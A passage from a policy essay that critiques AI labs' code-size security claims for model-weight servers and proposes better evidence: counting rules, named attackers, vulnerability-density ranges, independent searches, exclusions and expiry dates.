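Engineers easily make omissions like these because they think of the code they wrote as the product. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any software running inside the protected area, such as the Linux kernel or the machine-learning library PyTorch, endangers that area. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Hardware-Software Co-design for Efficient Intra-Enclave Isolation* that putting a program into an enclave with all its libraries "bloats" the trusted computing base. The accelerator, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, adds more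 code. Thiergart and colleagues note that the memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a trusted execution environment in the main processor.

Apple set a stricter precedent when it extended its service to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) counts every component, from the firmware through the operating systems to the application, as part of the trusted computing base. It does so even though the servers use Intel TDX, which is meant to remove the need to trust much of that software. A lab could likewise count every component at first, and exclude one only after explaining why its failure could not expose the weights.

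The boundary may also extend beyond the server. Suppose a cloud company's key-management service holds the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could edit the service's access rules and decrypt a stolen copy elsewhere, without attacking the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this risk and report that RAND's two highest security levels require the key to stay inside the trusted execution environment.

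### State the counting rule

A lab that cites a code-size figure should state the software version, build settings and counting tool, and whether the count includes header files, generated files and unused parts of libraries. It should also give the size of the compiled program, which exposes some of the tricks that can shrink a source-code count.

The claim "98% fewer than Linux" needs a separate rule because Linux has no single size. The table compares the 45,000 lines with several figures for Linux, four of which come from a 2013 study by Kurmus and colleagues.

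| What "Linux" means | Lines | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All the source code of version 6.4 | 24 million | 99.8% |
| A standard kernel | 6,080,858 | 99.3% |
| The part of it within reach of one program | 2,403,022 | 98.1% |
| A kernel tailored to a web server | 895,513 | 95.0% |
| The part of that within reach of one program | 425,361 | 89.4% |

The largest figure for Linux is 56 times the smallest, even though the percentages look fairly similar. A reader would learn more from the two line counts than from the percentage. A fair comparison would also count the same things on both sides, so a total that omits the server's libraries and firmware should not be compared with the total for a complete operating system.

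### Name the attacker and the entry points

"State attackers" could mean a small team working for a government ministry, or it could mean the adversary in the SL5 draft, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The lab has to specify which attacker it means and what access that attacker starts with.

One attacker might be a customer who can only send requests to the model. Another might have already taken over the host, which is the ordinary software that starts the trusted execution environment and carries its messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the second kind of attacker, who controls everything outside that environment.

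An attacker who controls the host has many more entry points than a customer does. The protected software has to fetch the encrypted weights, look up network addresses and request keys, and the attacker can answer each request with malformed data. For example, a call graph might show that the customer can reach 80,000 lines of code and the attacker can reach 650,000. Both figures should include the code of the barriers themselves, such as login checks.

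The customer's 80,000 lines exceed the 45,000 in the announcement, though they are only 2.5 percent of the whole. Requests pass through the lab's code into the libraries and the kernel, so a count of the lab's own code measures neither all the trusted code nor the code an attacker can reach.

### Give a density range and its reference class

To estimate the number of vulnerabilities from lines of code, the lab needs a vulnerability density, and it should name the reference class, the group of similar programs that the density comes from. The code that Intel added to the TDX module had about 0.2 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and four OpenSSL releases had about 1.2. Both are security-critical code written mostly by specialists, so 0.2 to 1.2 is a reasonable range for the server until better evidence is available.

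The last column applies the earlier probability model, assuming that an attacker can find and use 1 percent of the vulnerabilities.

| Attacker | Reachable lines | Expected vulnerabilities | Chance of at least one usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 80,000 | 16 to 96 | 15 to 62% |
| Somebody who controls the host | 650,000 | 130 to 780 | 73 to over 99% |

An operation with a billion dollars could surely use more than 1 percent. At 10 percent, even the customer's chance would be at least 80 percent. These figures are too uncertain to publish as a forecast, but they show that having only 45,000 lines of code does not establish that a system resists state attackers.

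The choice of reference class deserves as much scrutiny as the line count. Android's figure of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust covers only memory-safety flaws. Even if the lab wrote its own code in Rust, the figure may not apply to the whole server, because the libraries, kernel and firmware may be in C.

### Add the results of independent searches

A search of the server itself is better evidence than the record of similar programs. The lab should report who searched, for how long, with which tools and how much access, and what they found. Suppose one outside team finds 14 vulnerabilities in the 80,000 lines and another finds 10, with five on both lists. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of about 28. The teams have found 19 of these, so about nine remain. The estimated total works out to 0.35 per thousand lines, near the low end of the range from the reference class.

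The lab could check for shared blind spots by planting 20 realistic flaws in a copy of the code and recording which each team finds.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND also recommends a standing team for models at the highest security level. The team would look for unknown vulnerabilities in every component that protects the weights, including components from outside suppliers.

Apple invites anyone to look for flaws in its Private Cloud Compute servers. It publishes the software for each version, provides tools for running it on a Mac, and pays people who report flaws. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a top reward of $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions the attacker chooses. According to SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, outside researchers used these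 tools in 2026 to find a flaw in a program that runs while the server starts. The flaw allowed an attacker to write configuration files that attestation did not check, and Apple paid the researchers $150,000.

The results of a reward programme are harder to interpret than those of a commissioned search. If nobody reports a flaw for a year, the software may be very good, or few people may have looked. A lab that cites its reward programme should also report what it knows about how much effort researchers put in, such as how many were active.

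### List what code size cannot cover

Even a perfect count of reachable code would miss some of the easiest ways to steal weights. For example, an employee with permission to copy them does not need a vulnerability. The SL5 draft therefore requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on weights and assigns every job one of five levels of vetting and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

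An attacker can also tamper with the software before it reaches the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the computers that build the protected program "an extremely fruitful target". They cite a 2016 talk showing that one set of tools for building enclaves arrived over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could replace the tools. The best defence they describe is a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs.

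Hardware sabotage doesn't have to involve code. Cankaya cites researchers who weakened a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without adding any circuits. Such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

Physical attacks are another gap, because the makers of commercial accelerators exclude them from the threats they promise to resist. Apple photographs the components of its own servers at high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the machines reach the data centre.

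Old versions of the software can also undo the benefit of a smaller new one. If the key-management service still accepts a retired version with a known flaw, an attacker can run that version, break into it and ask for the key. The lab should therefore list every version that can still obtain the key.

A lab can reduce the damage from several of these threats by restricting how fast data can leave. The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit on outgoing data from each Weight Enclave, low enough to make stealing the weights impractically slow, but does not yet propose a figure. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 100 kilobytes per second, an attacker who controlled all 3.2 million lines would need 231 days to send them out, even using the whole connection. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the model's normal output. It would not stop somebody from walking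 out with a disk, or protect smaller secrets such as the lab's training methods.

### Set an expiry date

A security claim becomes less reliable over time, even if the software stays the same, because attackers' tools improve. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's rules. A search for vulnerabilities that ended before such a model existed provides little evidence about what an attacker could find with one.

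Labs already review some of their security arrangements regularly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating the document as its processes and legal obligations change. The SL5 draft would have labs repeat background checks every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs. An expiry date on a security claim is stricter than a promise to update, because the claim lapses unless somebody renews it. Six months would be a reasonable maximum for claims about the weight server, and they should expire sooner if the lab changes the trusted software or somebody releases a much stronger AI model.

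The lab could then replace its announcement with this:

> The security of our weight server depends on about 3.2 million lines of code, plus accelerator firmware whose size we do not know. A customer who can only send requests can reach about 80,000 of those lines. Two outside teams searched those 80,000 lines and found 19 vulnerabilities, which we have fixed. The overlap between their findings suggests that about nine remain, and there may be more. This statement does not cover employees, attackers who control the host, tampering with software or hardware before installation, or physical access. It expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we change the server's software or a much stronger AI model becomes available.

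The new statement is less impressive and does not mention state attackers. To claim resistance to them, the lab would need separate evidence on everything the statement excludes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project behind the SL5 draft, states that the best current practices at leading labs do not reach SL5.

### What a size figure can show

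A line count is good evidence of how much work a review will take. If a reviewer can read 200 lines an hour, the 80,000 lines a customer can reach would take 400 hours, and all 3.2 million would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one person. A lab's claim that its engineers have read all the trusted code is believable for 80,000 lines but probably not for 3.2 million. AI tools reduce the work of searching, but somebody still has to check the findings and decide what the code should do.

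A count is also useful for tracking one system over time, if the counting rule stays the same. If the code within a customer's reach grows from 80,000 lines to 95,000 in six months, an assessor knows to ask what the lab added and whether anyone has searched it for flaws. Asking this about version 1.5 of the TDX module would have led to live migration, the source of most of the flaws that later reviewers found.

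A difference in code size between two systems supports a security claim only if it is very large, because vulnerability densities vary so much. A percentage reduction in code does not imply the same reduction in vulnerabilities, as BoringSSL's record shows. A line count cannot show that a design is sound, that an attacker will fail or that no vulnerabilities remain.

### How labs could game the count

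If customers or regulators reward low line counts, engineers will have a reason to lower them even when that doesn't make the system safer. Some of the changes below would make the system more dangerous, and one improvement would raise the count.

| Change | Lines in the lab's own code | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Move the code that reads requests into firmware | Fall | Worse if the firmware has more privileges |
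| Replace the lab's code with a large general-purpose library | Fall | Depends on the library, but more code may be within reach |
| Generate code from a short template and count only the template | Fall | None |
| Put several instructions on each line | Fall | None, though review gets harder |
| Delete checks on incoming data | Fall | Worse |
| Move key management from a cloud service into the protected area | Rise | Better against a stolen administrator account |

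Moving code into firmware is the most worrying of these, because people rarely inspect firmware and a flaw there can defeat the protections above it. Thiergart and colleagues explain that an accelerator's firmware carries out all its other protections, so an attacker who can change the firmware can switch off memory isolation and attestation. Apple's rule of counting all code from the firmware up removes the incentive to move code there.

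Leaving only libraries out of the count is harder to police, since using a well-tested library is often better than writing new code. The lab can report separate counts for its own code and for libraries, so that readers can see if one fell while the other rose. To include code produced from templates, it can count the generated files after the build. Comparing the line count with the size of the compiled program reveals whether code has been crowded onto fewer lines, because putting ten instructions on one line does not shrink the machine code.

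No counting rule can detect the last two changes in the table. An assessor has to look at which checks were removed and whether the system still depends on a service whose code was not counted. For this reason, a lab should not set its engineers a target for lines of code, even if it tracks the number. Jain and colleagues' objection to such targets is stronger for a weight server, where the checks on incoming data may be among the easiest lines to cut.

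Redundancy can also make a good design look bad when judged by total code size. Cankaya proposes that at least three parties each bring a separate computer to evaluate the evidence, and that all results be compared before any leave the room. This at least triples the hardware and software. But each party relies mainly on its own computer, and an attacker who wanted to forge a result would have to compromise all the computers in the same way. The relevant figure is the size of each party's trusted computing base, together with evidence that the computers have few components in common.

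### Would so much detail help attackers?

A lab might object that publishing a list of components, entry points and remaining flaws would help attackers. The objection is strongest for flaws that the lab has not yet fixed and for the layout of its internal network. Attackers also have few chances to learn which software runs on a weight server with no outside connection, so the list would save them some work.

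The objection is weaker for the program itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the software inside the protected area is not normally secret and must not contain secrets, because somebody could extract them by reverse engineering the program. They want everyone who depends on the software to be able to audit its source code, either through shared ownership or because it is open source. Apple goes further by publishing every production version of its server software, though it releases only part of the source code.

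Outside assessors can examine the more sensitive details in confidence. The lab would publish the totals, the counting rule, the assumed attacker, the exclusions and the expiry date. It would also give the assessors the call graph, the exact software versions, the unfixed flaws and the full search reports. The assessors would then publish their opinion on whether this evidence supports the public statement. Similar arrangements already exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a security firm's published report on Amazon's claim that its staff cannot get into customers' machines on its Nitro system. Google reviewed Intel's TDX module before its release and published its findings after Intel had dealt with them.

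Confidential review works only if the assessors are free to disagree in public. Otherwise, a lab that chooses the assessors, pays them and can block their report could use their name to support a claim they had rejected. The lab may reasonably ask them to delay publishing the details of an unfixed flaw, but not to hide that they found the lab's public statement misleading.

The other objection is that this work would slow research. Counting lines takes minutes once an engineer has set up the tool, but mapping reachable code and running two paid searches could take months. The amount of work depends on how much software the lab puts near the weights. The SL5 draft applies its strictest rules only inside the Weight Enclaves and still lets researchers and AI models run untested experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

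The same evidence can also cover more than one model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the protected program be a general loader that receives the weights and the model's design as data. A lab could then replace the model without changing the program or repeating the whole assessment. But if the program needs a new version every week, a six-month assessment will be out of date almost immediately, and the assessors will have to concentrate on reviewing the changes.
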